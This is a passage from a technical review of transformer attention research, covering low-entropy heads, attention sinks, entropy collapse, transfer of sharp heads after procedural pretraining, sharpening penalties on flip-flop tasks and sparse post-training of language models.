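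A hybrid model's state-space layers can gather broad context, so its attention layers can be used to retrieve exact tokens. Qwen3-0.6B moves information between positions only through attention, so some of its heads must average over a broad context.

The most important difference may be how the researchers chose the heads. Chen and colleagues required low entropy on all 11 tasks, which favours heads that attend to the first token or a neighbour whatever the text contains. A retrieval head that becomes sharp only when it finds a match would not qualify. Michalak and Abreu chose the sharpest heads while the model was running, so they could have included any head that had just found the hidden sentence. The two groups of "low entropy" heads may therefore hardly overlap. Applying both selection methods to the same model, with random heads from the same layers as a control, would show how much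 the choice matters.

### Measuring specialisation without entropy

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked specialisation by measuring the complexity of each head with the local learning coefficient, in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. Urdshals and Urdshals applied the same measure to whole sorting models.

The coefficient has two refined versions. The weight-refined version varies only one head's weights and keeps the rest of the model fixed, so it describes that head. The data-refined version uses the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as code, instead of the training data. Combining the two gives an estimate of how much information a head holds about that kind of text.

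They applied these measures to a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged. An algorithm that had no information about what the heads did grouped the curves by shape, and this reproduced the division into previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and heads that had memorised common combinations of tokens. In the second layer, induction heads had low coefficients, as expected if a short rule describes what they do. Heads that had memorised more combinations had higher coefficients.

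At the end of training, the model's two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on the training data, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Wang and colleagues predicted from this that the head was partly specialised in code, and tested the prediction by ablation. Removing that head did the most harm where the repeated pattern involved punctuation or special characters, while the other head mattered more for natural language. Two heads can therefore use the same copying mechanism but matter for different parts of the data, and their average entropies may not show this difference.

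The method also revealed a first-layer head that changed its role. At step 8,500, it helped predict one set of common token combinations. By step 50,000, it was helping a second-layer head match brackets. Patching showed that the second-layer head had come to depend on the first layer for nested brackets, but only slightly for simple ones.

Nobody knows the true coefficients of transformers, so Wang and colleagues trust the order of the heads more than the numbers.

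### How many heads are sharp

Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi (2026), in *Gated Recurrent Transformers*, counted the sharp heads in one trained language model. The model applies the same five layers six times in succession, and these layers contain 100 heads. The researchers put each head in one category:

| Category | Criterion | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Entropy below 1 nat | 2 |
| Previous-token | More than 0.35 of the weight on the previous token | 3 |
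| Self-attending | More than 0.35 of the weight on the current token | 2 |
| Broad | Entropy above 4 nats | 7 |
| General | None of the above | 86 |

The sharpest head had an entropy of 0.298 nats and placed 0.878 of its attention on the previous token. The average over all heads was 3.00 nats on the first pass through the layers, equivalent to about 20 effective tokens. It fell to 2.77 on the fourth pass and rose slightly afterwards. Every pass used the same weights, so these changes came from the input to each pass, not from training. Individual heads behaved largely the same way on every pass.

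The counts depend on the criteria. Elsewhere in the same paper, Hegazy and colleagues count 14 previous-token heads, 11 self-attending heads and 8 broad ones. The census also leaves out the 120 heads in the layers that the model applies only once.

The census classifies heads by their average entropy, so its figure of two sharp heads in 100 probably underestimates how many ever produce a near one-hot pattern. A head that attends to a single token at 30% of positions and has an entropy of 4 nats at the rest averages 2.8 nats. It would count as general, even if it copies a token every time it becomes sharp.

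## Low entropy without copying: attention sinks and entropy collapse

A head can have near one-hot attention without copying. In most trained language models, many heads put much of their weight on an attention sink, usually the first token, which adds almost nothing to their output. Attention can also become near one-hot when training goes wrong, which researchers call entropy collapse. Entropy falls in both cases, as it does when a head learns to copy.

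Nguyen and colleagues divided long inputs into blocks of 128 tokens and found which block received the most attention from each head. It was either the first block or the most recent one for 91.3% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 98.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. These figures combine attention sinks with heads that attend to nearby tokens, so they do not show how many heads are idle.

### Equal entropy, different output

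Suppose that two heads each see 64 tokens, put 0.98 of their weight on one token and spread the rest evenly over the others. Both have an entropy of about 0.18 nats. Suppose also that, after multiplication by the output matrix, the first token's value vector has length 0.05 and every other token's has length 1.

One head attends to a token in the middle of the sequence. Its output has a length of at least 0.96 and points almost exactly in the direction of that token's value vector, so it copies the token's content. The other head attends just as sharply to the first token, but its output has a length of at most 0.07, so it writes almost nothing.

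This arrangement is useful because softmax weights must sum to one. A head's output is therefore close to zero only if the values cancel out or most of the weight falls on a token with a small value.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* finds that the first token in LLaMA3-8B attracts so much weight because its key points in nearly the same direction as most queries. This alignment outweighs the effect of the key's length, which is shorter than that of other keys and by itself would lower the token's logits. The first token can attend only to itself, so its internal vector does not depend on the rest of the text. From an early layer on, this vector is also far longer than those of other tokens.

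When the whole input consisted of copies of one token, every position had the same internal vector, and the share of heads with a sink fell from 99% to zero. In GPT2-XL, whose position embeddings still distinguish the copies, it fell only from 77% to 62%.

### When sinks form in training

The same researchers trained models with about 60 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 0.3 of its attention weight on average. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and became more common afterwards. By the end of training, 18% of heads had one.

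Lower learning rates delayed the sinks and made them weaker. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of heads with a sink from 18% to 41%, although the validation loss rose from 3.73 to 3.80. At a weight decay of 5, the model learned poorly and had almost no sinks. Moderate weight decay may therefore sharpen attention overall, because it sharpens attention by favouring small values more than it evens attention out by shrinking the queries and keys.

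Sinks also require enough varied data. The researchers found that the sinks disappeared with less text but the same number of training steps, and checked that overfitting did not explain this.

The sink does not have to be the first token. When the researchers placed the same token second or third in every training sequence, the sink formed there instead. They also gave each head an extra key whose value was fixed at zero. About 73% of heads then used this key as their sink and none used the first token, and validation loss hardly changed. When they instead gave this key a large fixed value, the sink mostly moved back to the first token. The models evidently needed somewhere to put attention without affecting the output, and the first token normally served that purpose.

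### A head that copies on some inputs and idles on others

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single head can alternate between copying and idling. The task uses a Markov chain with 64 symbols and a start marker. After most symbols, the chain determines the probabilities of the next one. Three symbols are triggers, and each is followed by a copy of the symbol before it. If "t" is a trigger, for example, "h t" is followed by "h".

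A transformer with one layer and one head solved the task almost perfectly. After a trigger, the head attended to the preceding symbol, which the model had to copy. After any other symbol, it attended to the start marker, which had the smallest value vector. Without the head's output, the model could no longer copy, but its other predictions were unaffected because the MLP made those from the current symbol alone.

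The head is sharp in both states, so its average entropy cannot show how often it copies. Both kinds of prediction were close to optimal by step 1,000, but the sink kept growing after that, with the marker's logit still rising and its value still shrinking.

Guo and colleagues explain this by a feedback loop. If the marker has a small value, moving attention to it reduces the unwanted output from other tokens, so its logit rises. The extra attention then makes the marker's value even smaller. They proved that if the marker's value is held constant, its logit grows like ½ ln t, where t is training time, so training 100 times longer adds about 2.3 to the logit.

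The proof assumes that the MLP has already learned the chain and that the other tokens' values stay fixed. Under the same assumptions, the loss can reach its minimum with a marker logit of any size, so the task does not require a strong sink. A model that used ReLU attention instead of softmax, so that its weights did not have to sum to one, solved the task in about 200 steps without forming a sink. Switching from Adam to plain stochastic gradient descent did not remove the sinks, but it kept the first token's internal vector from becoming unusually long.

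They found a similar head in Llama 2-7B. It attended to the first token on Wikipedia text but to other tokens on computer code. Removing it greatly increased the loss on code but had little effect on Wikipedia text. They also used published checkpoints of OLMo-7B to track one layer during training. Attention to the first token and to full stops rose quickly in that layer, while the value vectors of these tokens shrank.

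### Do sinks prevent over-mixing?

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that sinks serve a purpose for the model as a whole. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens. After many layers, the tokens' vectors can become so similar that the model can no longer distinguish them, which is known as rank collapse. In a 24-layer GPT-2 trained for *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (Masumura and Taki, 2025), the distribution of cosine similarities between tokens had a strong peak at 1.

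A small change to one token reaches a later token through many paths across the layers. Barbero and colleagues derived an upper bound on the change's effect on the later token by multiplying the attention weights along each path and summing the products. If heads put most of their weight on the first token, the weights along most other paths become smaller and the change spreads less.

Replacing one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B changed the other tokens' vectors, and the change spread further when the start marker, which normally acts as the sink, was removed. This comparison may exaggerate how much the sink limits the spread, because the model could depend on the marker for other reasons. In the same study's small models, trained with a marker always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The wider spread in Gemma may therefore come partly from running the model under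 conditions that were absent from its training.

Their training experiment avoids this problem. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but with different context lengths. The models trained with a context of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained with longer contexts had many. The validation losses were similar. The increase in sinks fits the over-mixing account, but it would also occur if heads need to ignore more irrelevant tokens in longer texts.

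The evidence on model size is less consistent. Barbero and colleagues found that the share of heads putting at least 0.8 of their weight on the first token was 46% in LLaMA 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found clearly more sinks in larger models in only one of the five families it compared, Pythia. However, it used a threshold of 0.3, which 99% of heads in LLaMA3-8B already passed, leaving almost no room for an increase.

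Mechanisms other than sinks can also reduce mixing. Masumura and Taki passed a running average of the attention logits from each layer to the next. The tokens in their GPT-2 model stayed much more distinct, and its perplexity fell from 20.85 to 19.61.

### Models without sinks

A softmax head that has to output nothing at some positions needs something like a sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes this case for tasks in which the model's behaviour depends on a trigger. However, a head could also produce a small or constant output by spreading its attention over several tokens with suitable values. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, therefore attribute the concentration of attention on a single token to optimisation, based on their proof that value-softmax training approaches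 one-hot attention.

They tested different kinds of attention in two-layer models that had to learn induction. The inputs were mostly random tokens, so the induction heads usually had nothing to copy. The researchers counted how many heads put more than 90% of their weight on the first token when there was nothing to copy. These sinks were consistently more common when the attention function produced positive weights and rescaled them to sum to one.

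Attention sinks depend more on rescaling the attention weights to sum to one than on the exponential function in softmax. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, a model with sigmoid attention had sinks in 30% of its heads when its attention weights summed to one and in only 0.4% when they did not. The version without rescaling also had a slightly lower loss, 3.70 instead of 3.74. In a model with a billion parameters, sigmoid attention without rescaling cut the share of heads with sinks from 45% to 2.5%, while the loss rose slightly from 3.07 to 3.10. Models can therefore learn well without sinks if their attention function lets a head reduce its output in another way. A learned gate that multiplies a head's output by a number between zero and one would also allow this.

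### Telling a sink from a copying head

The simplest check is to record which position receives the largest weight on each input. A head that attends to the first token whatever the input is probably using it as a sink. The check has to cover individual positions, because averages can hide heads that alternate between using a sink and attending elsewhere. It also has to allow for sinks at other tokens, such as full stops in OLMo-7B. On structured data, it helps to begin every sequence with a marker that the rule never uses. Otherwise the model may use the first token as a sink and sometimes also need to copy it.

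Leaving out the sink and rescaling the remaining weights gives a second entropy. In the example with 64 tokens, the copying head's entropy stays at about 0.18 nats, while the idle head's rises from 0.18 to 4.14. This second entropy describes only 2% of the idle head's weight, so it should not replace the ordinary entropy.

The lengths of a head's value vectors show how much it can write from each position. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to the start marker otherwise. Of the tokens they plotted, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the marker the shortest. A short value vector is good evidence that a head is idle, but a longer one doesn't prove that it is copying, because the head may add the same vector at every position, which acts as a constant bias. The copying scores from circuit studies can help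 distinguish these cases.

The result of an ablation depends on the text and on what replaces the head's output. The Llama 2 head would look useless if researchers tested it only on Wikipedia. If a head always writes the same vector, replacing its output with its average changes nothing, whereas replacing it with zero removes that constant bias. Researchers should remove the head's output rather than the sink token, since removing the token affects every head that uses it.

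### Entropy collapse

Zhai and colleagues introduced the term "entropy collapse" in 2023 for very low attention entropy that accompanies unstable training. While training image transformers, they measured entropy averaged over all positions, heads and examples. Brief dips in entropy coincided with swings in the loss. When they doubled the learning rate, entropy fell to nearly zero in all layers and training diverged.

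The paper's lower bound on entropy falls quickly as the query and key weights grow. If the query and key matrices each grow by 41%, their product doubles, and so does the largest possible logit gap. With 64 tokens, doubling the gap from 8 to 16 lowers the minimum entropy from 0.19 to about 0.0001 nats. This is only the lowest entropy the weights allow, and the actual entropy can be much higher.

They also give a reason why the weights can grow so fast. Adam scales each entry of an update separately, so the update's largest singular value can grow with the square root of the matrix's width. At the same learning rate, a matrix four times as wide could therefore change twice as much in one step.

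Their remedy, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix W with

Ŵ = (γ / σ(W)) W

where σ(W) is the largest singular value of W and γ is a learned number that starts at 1. The largest singular value of Ŵ is then γ, so the optimiser controls the matrix's overall size through a single number. The network can still represent the same functions as before.

On an image classification task, a standard model trained successfully with only one of eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up. With σReparam, all eight succeeded, even without layer normalisation. Its best version reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for a well-tuned standard model. Fixing γ instead of learning it reduced accuracy to 69.8%. Preventing the weights from growing at all seems to harm the model, perhaps partly because heads need large logits to attend selectively.

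Entropy collapse, in which attention becomes too concentrated, can also come from the starting weights. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) describes it as one of two failures that a poor initialisation can cause. The other is rank collapse, a nearly opposite problem in which tokens become too similar.

### Sensitivity to the spread of the logits

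Hong and Lee (2025), in *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers*, trace the collapse to how strongly softmax reacts to the variance of the logits. If n logits come from a normal distribution with a small variance σ², the expected entropy is approximately

ln n − (n − 1)σ² / 2n

and it keeps falling as the variance grows. In an example with 200 tokens, where the maximum is 5.3 nats, the entropy was 4.9 at a standard deviation of 1, 2.3 at 4 and 0.012 at 8. An alternative that applies ReLU to the queries and keys and then normalises their products stayed at about 5.0.

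The comparison of these methods used a billion-parameter language model and a small model made only of attention layers. In both, softmax entropy fell and the gradients grew. The effect was sharper in the small model. Its entropy dropped to zero early in training and its gradients exploded at the same step, which shows that entropy can collapse without MLPs.

Hong and Lee link the two events through the Frobenius norm of the attention matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For 768 tokens, the norm is 1 if every position attends evenly and 27.7 if every position attends to only one token. They argue that a larger norm increases the gradients.

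The Frobenius norm of the attention matrix is 27.7 whether 768 positions each attend to a different token or all attend to the same one, so it cannot distinguish a head that copies from many places from one that has collapsed onto a single token. This difference is important because it changes the gradients that the value vectors receive. When each position attends to a different token, every value vector receives the gradient from one position, but when they all attend to the same token, its value vector receives the gradients from all 768.

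### Limiting the logits

A common remedy is to apply layer normalisation to the queries and keys before taking their dot products. With vectors of 64 entries and no learned scale, each normalised query and key has length 8. Dividing the dot products by √64 then keeps the logits between −8 and 8. Two logits can still differ by 16, which is more than enough for a near one-hot pattern over thousands of tokens. Hong and Lee caution that the softmax remains sensitive to variance, so the result depends on the scale that follows the normalisation.

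They also measured how much the small model's final loss worsened across learning rates from 0.00001 to 10. Lower scores mean more stable training. Ordinary softmax scored 2.30, σReparam 2.18, query-key normalisation 1.14 and the ReLU version 1.03. σReparam hardly helped here, unlike on images, but the small model was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent on a simple regression task.

Clipping is a more selective way to limit logits because it changes only heads whose largest logit exceeds a chosen limit. The training program scales down those heads' query and key matrices, for example dividing both by √2 to halve the logits.

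### Does low entropy cause the instability?

The best evidence for a causal link is an experiment in which Zhai and colleagues suddenly multiplied all attention logits by ten. When they did this during the early warm-up phase, entropy dropped almost to zero, the curvature of the loss rose above the level at which training steps diverge, and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, although it ended with lower accuracy.

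However, multiplying the logits by ten also makes them ten times as sensitive to changes in the query and key matrices. The experiment therefore shows that a sudden increase in logit scale can destabilise training, but not that low entropy is responsible. It is similarly unclear whether σReparam succeeds by preventing low entropy, because the researchers applied it to every linear layer, including those outside attention.

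Low entropy is not enough to cause instability. LLaMA 3.1 405B trained successfully with strong sinks in nearly 80% of its heads. Baherwani and colleagues lowered entropy by adding a constant to the logits of relevant positions, and their models learned faster. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) reports that falls in attention entropy coincided closely with the stages of development it identified in training.

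Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, offers a way to separate useful sharpening from a dangerous increase in sensitivity. If every logit may shift by a small amount, the largest possible total change in the attention weights is proportional to

θ = 4 max p(S)(1 − p(S))

where p(S) is the total weight on a set of tokens S and the maximum is over all such sets. An even split between two tokens gives θ = 1, the highest possible value, although the entropy is only 0.69 nats. With 0.98 of the weight on one token, θ is about 0.08, and for one-hot weights it is zero.

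In three training runs of language models with 774 million parameters, normalised entropy fell from 0.987 to 0.726, which means attention became much more selective. But θ remained close to 1 for at least half of the measured positions in every layer, so most of the attention could still respond to training.

Emadi also derived an upper bound on how much an attention layer's output changes when its input changes. Part of the bound is proportional to θ times the sizes of the query and key matrices. If a copying head scores its target token far above the others, θ is small, so the head can stay stable even with large weights. If two tokens are nearly tied, θ is close to 1, and large weights make the head switch between them after a tiny change in the input. This suggests that large logits are more dangerous at positions where no token is clearly ahead.

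One test would lower entropy with a fixed bias while keeping the query and key matrices small. Another would enlarge those matrices while mixing in enough uniform attention to keep entropy high. If only the second destabilised training, low entropy would be a symptom of growing logits rather than the cause of the instability.

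## Interventions: transferring sharp heads and forcing sharpness

To test whether sharp attention helps a model learn, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, either transferred sharp heads to a new model or penalised it for spreading its attention. For the transfers, they trained small transformers on sequences that follow simple rules, then moved some or all of the weights into a new model and trained it on a different task. Transferring a few sharp heads preserved the whole benefit of the first round of training, but the penalty did not reproduce it.

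### From brackets and stacks to retrieval

The first stage used one of several kinds of data:

- **Transformed lists.** The model reads a random list and writes it out again in a changed form, such as reversed, sorted or without duplicates. In the simplest version, it just copies the list.
- **A stack.** The model reads instructions that put a symbol on top of a pile or take the top one off, then writes what is left from top to bottom. After "1 2 3 remove", the answer is "2 1".
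- **Brackets.** In the nested version, each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open, as in ( [ { } ] ). A looser version lets pairs cross, as in ( [ { ] ) }.
- **A cellular automaton.** The model predicts the next state of a one-dimensional automaton with two colours, known as Rule 110.

The second stage was a retrieval task. The model read 30 marker-value pairs, followed by one of the markers again, and had to output that marker's value, which it could do with an induction circuit. The model had two layers with four heads each, and its internal vectors had only 16 entries. All its weights could change during the 10,000 steps of retrieval training.

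Average accuracy over ten runs was 11.3% without the first stage and 98.3% after training on nested brackets of four types. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols within each bracket sequence, accuracy was only 10.3%, so the benefit came from the order of the brackets, not their frequencies.

The result also depended on which weights they moved:

| First stage | All weights moved | Only attention layers moved | Only MLPs moved |
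|---|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets, four types | 98.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |
| Stack | 55.2% | 98.9% | 7.1% |
| Copying a list | 18.8% | 99.0% | 7.0% |
| Reversing a list | 33.3% | 98.6% | 7.3% |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| Merging two lists | 9.8% | 11.7% | 8.2% |
| Rule 110 | 10.5% | 11.6% | 8.7% |

After training on a stack or on copying, transferring the attention layers alone was more useful than transferring the whole model. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the attention layers had learned something general, while the MLPs had learned details of the first task that interfered with the next.

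Brackets are different, because neither the attention layers nor the MLPs helped when moved on their own. The position embeddings may be part of the reason. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, an earlier and shorter account of the work, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) moved these embeddings with the rest of the model if the first-stage sequences were long enough. The bracket sequences were long enough, with 128 tokens compared with 61 in the retrieval task, so heads trained on brackets may depend on the embeddings they learned with. The entropy tests below concern attention heads moved by themselves, so they cannot explain the rise to 98% after bracket training.

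Shinnick and colleagues leave open why nested brackets help with retrieval while crossing ones mostly do not. Perhaps only nested brackets force the model to look for a specific token. In a nested string, the type of the next closing bracket depends on one earlier bracket. If pairs can cross, the model only needs to know how many brackets of each type are still open, which it can work out with evenly spread attention.

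Results vary widely between runs. The 88.9% average for removing duplicates has a standard deviation of 27.1 points, about what nine runs near 98% and one run at the baseline would give. Some runs seem to escape a loss plateau within 10,000 steps, while others do not. The first stage may therefore speed up learning rather than make the task learnable, and longer runs without it would help to settle this.

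### Three tests of entropy

Jiang and colleagues measured each head's average entropy over 100 retrieval examples after both stages of training. In the model that had started with stack data, five of the eight heads had an entropy near 0.8 nats and the other three near 3.0.

An entropy of 0.8 nats corresponds to about 2.2 effective tokens. A head could have this entropy by putting 0.89 of its weight on one of 61 tokens and spreading the rest evenly, or by dividing most of its weight between two tokens. The other three heads, at 3.0 nats, attended to about 20 effective tokens. Their entropy is nearly the maximum if the average covers all positions in the sequence, because a head that always spread its attention evenly would average 3.16 nats.

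Next, they moved only three heads into a new model and trained it on the second task. With the three lowest-entropy heads, the new model did as well as with all eight, and sometimes better. With the three highest-entropy heads, it did about as well as a model that had skipped the first stage.

For the last test, Jiang and colleagues took a model that had skipped the first stage and added a penalty during retrieval training that pushed the entropy of three heads towards 0.8 nats. This model did much worse than the one with heads from stack training. They conclude that low entropy is a side effect of what the heads learned in the first stage, not the cause of the better performance.

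### Is low entropy only a side effect?

The transfer test is weaker evidence about entropy than it appears, because Jiang and colleagues chose the heads after retrieval training. Retrieval requires a model to pick one value out of 30, so the heads that do this are likely to be sharp by then. By choosing the sharpest heads, they may just have chosen the ones that the finished model used for retrieval. To test whether sharpness predicts usefulness, researchers would have to rank the heads by sharpness at the end of the first stage, before any retrieval training.

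A comparison with random heads from the same layers would also help. An induction circuit needs a head in each of two layers, so three heads from a single layer could not form one, whatever their entropy.

The penalty controls how sharp a head is but not where it looks. Let p be a token's attention weight. Gradient descent on the entropy H changes that token's logit at the rate

p (ln p + H)

which is positive only if p is greater than exp(−H), or one divided by the effective number of tokens. While a head's entropy is above the target, the penalty therefore favours tokens that already have more than this share of the weight, whether or not they are relevant. In a model with random initial weights, the relevant token will seldom be among the leaders. Once the head has settled on another token, the relevant one has so little weight that its logit hardly responds to the prediction loss either.

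Baherwani and colleagues added a bias towards the relevant positions, which also lowers entropy, but their models learned much faster. The two interventions differ in whether the sharpened head attends to the right place. The penalty's failure therefore shows that low entropy alone is not enough, but it does not show that low entropy is a side effect.

Heads may still need to be sharp to retrieve one value among many. In Michalak and Abreu's retrieval experiments, evening out the attention weights within a hidden sentence reduced accuracy as much as blocking attention to it. A similar test would start with heads from stack training and keep their entropy high with a penalty. If retrieval then failed, the heads would need sharpness to retrieve values, even though imposing sharpness cannot train them to attend to the right positions.

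Jiang and colleagues tried the entropy penalty only on the retrieval task, so it might work better on another task, such as one where the relevant position is always the same. They ruled out the possibility that the first stage helps merely by giving the weights a better size, which could also have lowered entropy because larger query and key weights allow sharper attention. When they shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys any pattern, accuracy after stack training fell from 98.9% to 17.2%. Adding moderate random noise instead reduced it to 50.8%.

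In larger models, transferring only the attention layers from the first stage helped most with code, while transferring only the MLPs helped most with ordinary English. Sharp heads are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the gains on English.

### Sharpening penalties on a one-bit memory

Sharpening penalties had worked better in an earlier study, *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences built from three kinds of instruction, each followed by a bit. "Write" stores the bit, "ignore" has no effect, and "read" must be followed by the bit most recently stored. In "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the next bit must be 0. A single head can fetch the stored bit by attending to the latest write.

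The training sequences had 512 tokens, and 80% of the instructions were "ignore". Liu and colleagues' standard model, with 19 million parameters, made no errors on new sequences of this kind but made occasional errors when the proportion of "ignore" instructions changed. They tested it on sparse sequences, where 98% of the instructions were "ignore" and the latest write was often far away, and on dense sequences, where only 10% were. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a running memory as it processes each token, was trained on a twentieth as much data and made no errors on either kind in any of 100 runs.

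Liu and colleagues suspected that attention was too diffuse over long sequences, so they penalised high entropy in every head. They also tried two similar penalties based on the size of the largest attention weights. On sparse sequences, sharpening cut errors roughly tenfold but never eliminated them. Settings that helped on sparse sequences often failed to help on dense ones.

Other remedies besides sharpening also worked. Large embedding dropout, which randomly blanks out half of the entries in the token vectors during training, reduced errors on sparse sequences by about a factor of 100. Training on a mixture that included sparse and dense sequences worked best, and 6 of 25 runs made no errors in the tests. The original model could therefore represent a nearly perfect solution, but training on the usual data did not reliably produce one.

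Attention maps from smaller models show why sharpening can't remove every error. Some sharpened heads became fixed on the first write in the sequence instead of the latest. Liu and colleagues suggest this happens because early tokens are visible from more positions and so receive more training signal. Another head attended to the correct write early in a long sequence, but at later positions it moved all its attention to nearby uninformative tokens.

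A head can attend sharply to the wrong position. For example, a head that adds 100 to the logit of every write and subtracts 1 for each position of distance correctly gives later writes higher logits than earlier ones. But if the latest write is 150 positions back, its logit is −50, which is lower than the current token's logit of 0. Multiplying every logit by ten makes the head sharper but doesn't change which position has the highest logit. Liu and colleagues proved a related result for one-layer models with a linear position signal, where even perfectly hard attention can select the wrong position unless the weights meet an exact condition.

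The attention weights of diffuse heads can also be misleading. Some models without a penalty gave more attention to an irrelevant token than to the correct write but still predicted the right bit, because the value vectors compensated and the correct write contributed most to the output.

These results suggest why a penalty helped Liu and colleagues but not Jiang and colleagues. The flip-flop models learned the task without a penalty, so many heads probably attended to roughly the right place, and the penalty could reduce the weight on irrelevant tokens. The best flip-flop runs also changed the penalty's strength during training. In the retrieval experiment, the model had not yet found the right tokens. Introducing the penalty there only after accuracy begins to rise would test whether timing explains the difference.

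Later work on flip-flop sequences changed how attention selects a position. Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *TRA*, argue that ordinary attention combines relevance and distance badly because it includes irrelevant tokens in the distance. Their version removes every token whose logit is zero or below, then measures distance by counting only the remaining tokens. A write followed by 150 ignores can therefore still be the nearest relevant token.

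This model got every sequence right in all four runs, on both sparse and dense data. The Differential Transformer, which reduces attention to irrelevant tokens but does not change how the model handles distance, got 77.8% of sparse sequences right, little better than the 72.8% of a standard model with rotary position embeddings. Making attention less diffuse was evidently not enough without a better way to find the latest write.

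The choice of attention mechanism can also matter more than chance differences between runs. *First Passage Attention* (2026) trained six kinds of attention on flip-flop sequences, with 15 runs each. Four kinds succeeded in every run and the other two in none, under a looser standard that allowed errors of up to 1%.

### Making a trained model's attention sparse

The penalties discussed so far apply to models that are still learning a task. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) instead started with already trained language models and removed as many attention connections as they could while keeping the loss almost unchanged.

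They put a gate on each connection between two positions. The gate from position j to position i is open with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), where σ is the sigmoid function, so the query and key that set the attention weight also control the gate. The head's output becomes

rᵢ = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where gᵢⱼ is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed. A closed gate removes the connection completely, which softmax alone cannot do.

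Training then minimises

(expected number of open gates) + λ (loss − target loss)

and adjusts λ as it goes. If the loss is above the target, λ rises and training concentrates on better predictions. If the loss is below the target, λ falls and more gates close. No one has to choose in advance how sparse a head should be, and different heads can keep different numbers of connections.

| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Connections kept |
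|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the targets, which correspond to small increases in perplexity, about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo.

GPT-2 processed sequences of 64 tokens, in which the causal mask allows 2,080 pairs of positions. If the percentage refers to these pairs, each head kept fewer than five connections per sequence on average, so most heads attended to nothing at most positions.

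The heads could stay inactive because their gated weights no longer have to sum to one, which also removes the main reason for attention sinks. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token dropped sharply after the third layer and was close to zero from the sixth layer on, while in the original model it stayed high through the later layers.

The circuits for copying became smaller too. Draye and colleagues gave both versions of GPT-2 a string of 18 letters followed by its first 17 letters, so the model had to supply the last one. They ranked the heads by their individual effect on the answer, then kept the top ones and replaced the activity of the rest. The sparse model needed 9 heads to preserve 90% of its preference for the correct letter, while the original needed 61 of its 144. On other tasks, such as choosing the right name and completing a year, the sparse models needed 1.4 to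 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer connections.

In the sparse model, the copying heads attended to a single earlier position at a fixed distance, as induction heads do on a string that repeats once. Because the string was always the same length, these heads could instead be selecting the position by its offset.

Removing most of the diffuse attention raised the loss only slightly, so these models did not need it to predict text about as well as before, and any useful information it carried was mostly available in other ways. However, the sparse models had extra training that the originals did not, which could hide part of the rise in loss. Draye and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller test by giving dense and sparse versions of Llama 3.2 1B the same further training on 5 billion tokens. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its connections and reached a similar loss.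 On a test of finding a planted fact in a long text, the dense version scored 91.8% and the sparse one 91.9%.

The original models may still have used their diffuse attention. Draye and colleagues note that keeping only the top few connections of a finished model, without retraining, breaks its performance. The retraining also changed how the models worked. On two tasks, only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same in the sparse and original GPT-2. A sparse head's surviving connections matched the strongest ones in the corresponding original head only 5–10% of the time, compared with 2–5% for heads paired at random.

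The large losses that Chen and colleagues saw after removing high-entropy heads from Qwen3-0.6B are therefore compatible with these results. The model as trained relied on those heads, but with retraining it might have learned to do the same work with fewer connections.

Draye and colleagues also trained two four-layer models from scratch, with one head per layer, to add two-digit numbers. The ordinary model spread information across nearly all the tokens. The sparse model, trained with a penalty on connections, attended first to the digits it had to add, then to the carry when there was one. Both gave correct sums, but only the sparse model's attention maps made the steps of the addition easy to follow.

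## Comparisons with known algorithms: does sharpness track what was learned?

When researchers know an algorithm that solves a task, they can compare a model's attention weights with those the algorithm requires. A model may learn the algorithm without its heads becoming sharp, or develop sharp heads while learning something else. Jiang and colleagues transferred low-entropy heads and showed that some are useful for a new task, but they did not show that these heads carry out a particular algorithm.

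### Attention that should fade with distance

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, predicted a diffuse attention pattern from the data and then found it in trained models. Their data came from Mess3, a family of hidden Markov models, which produce visible symbols from a state that the observer can't see. Mess3 has three hidden states, each with its own symbol. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x and otherwise stays put. It then emits the current state's symbol with probability α and otherwise emits one of the other two with equal probability.

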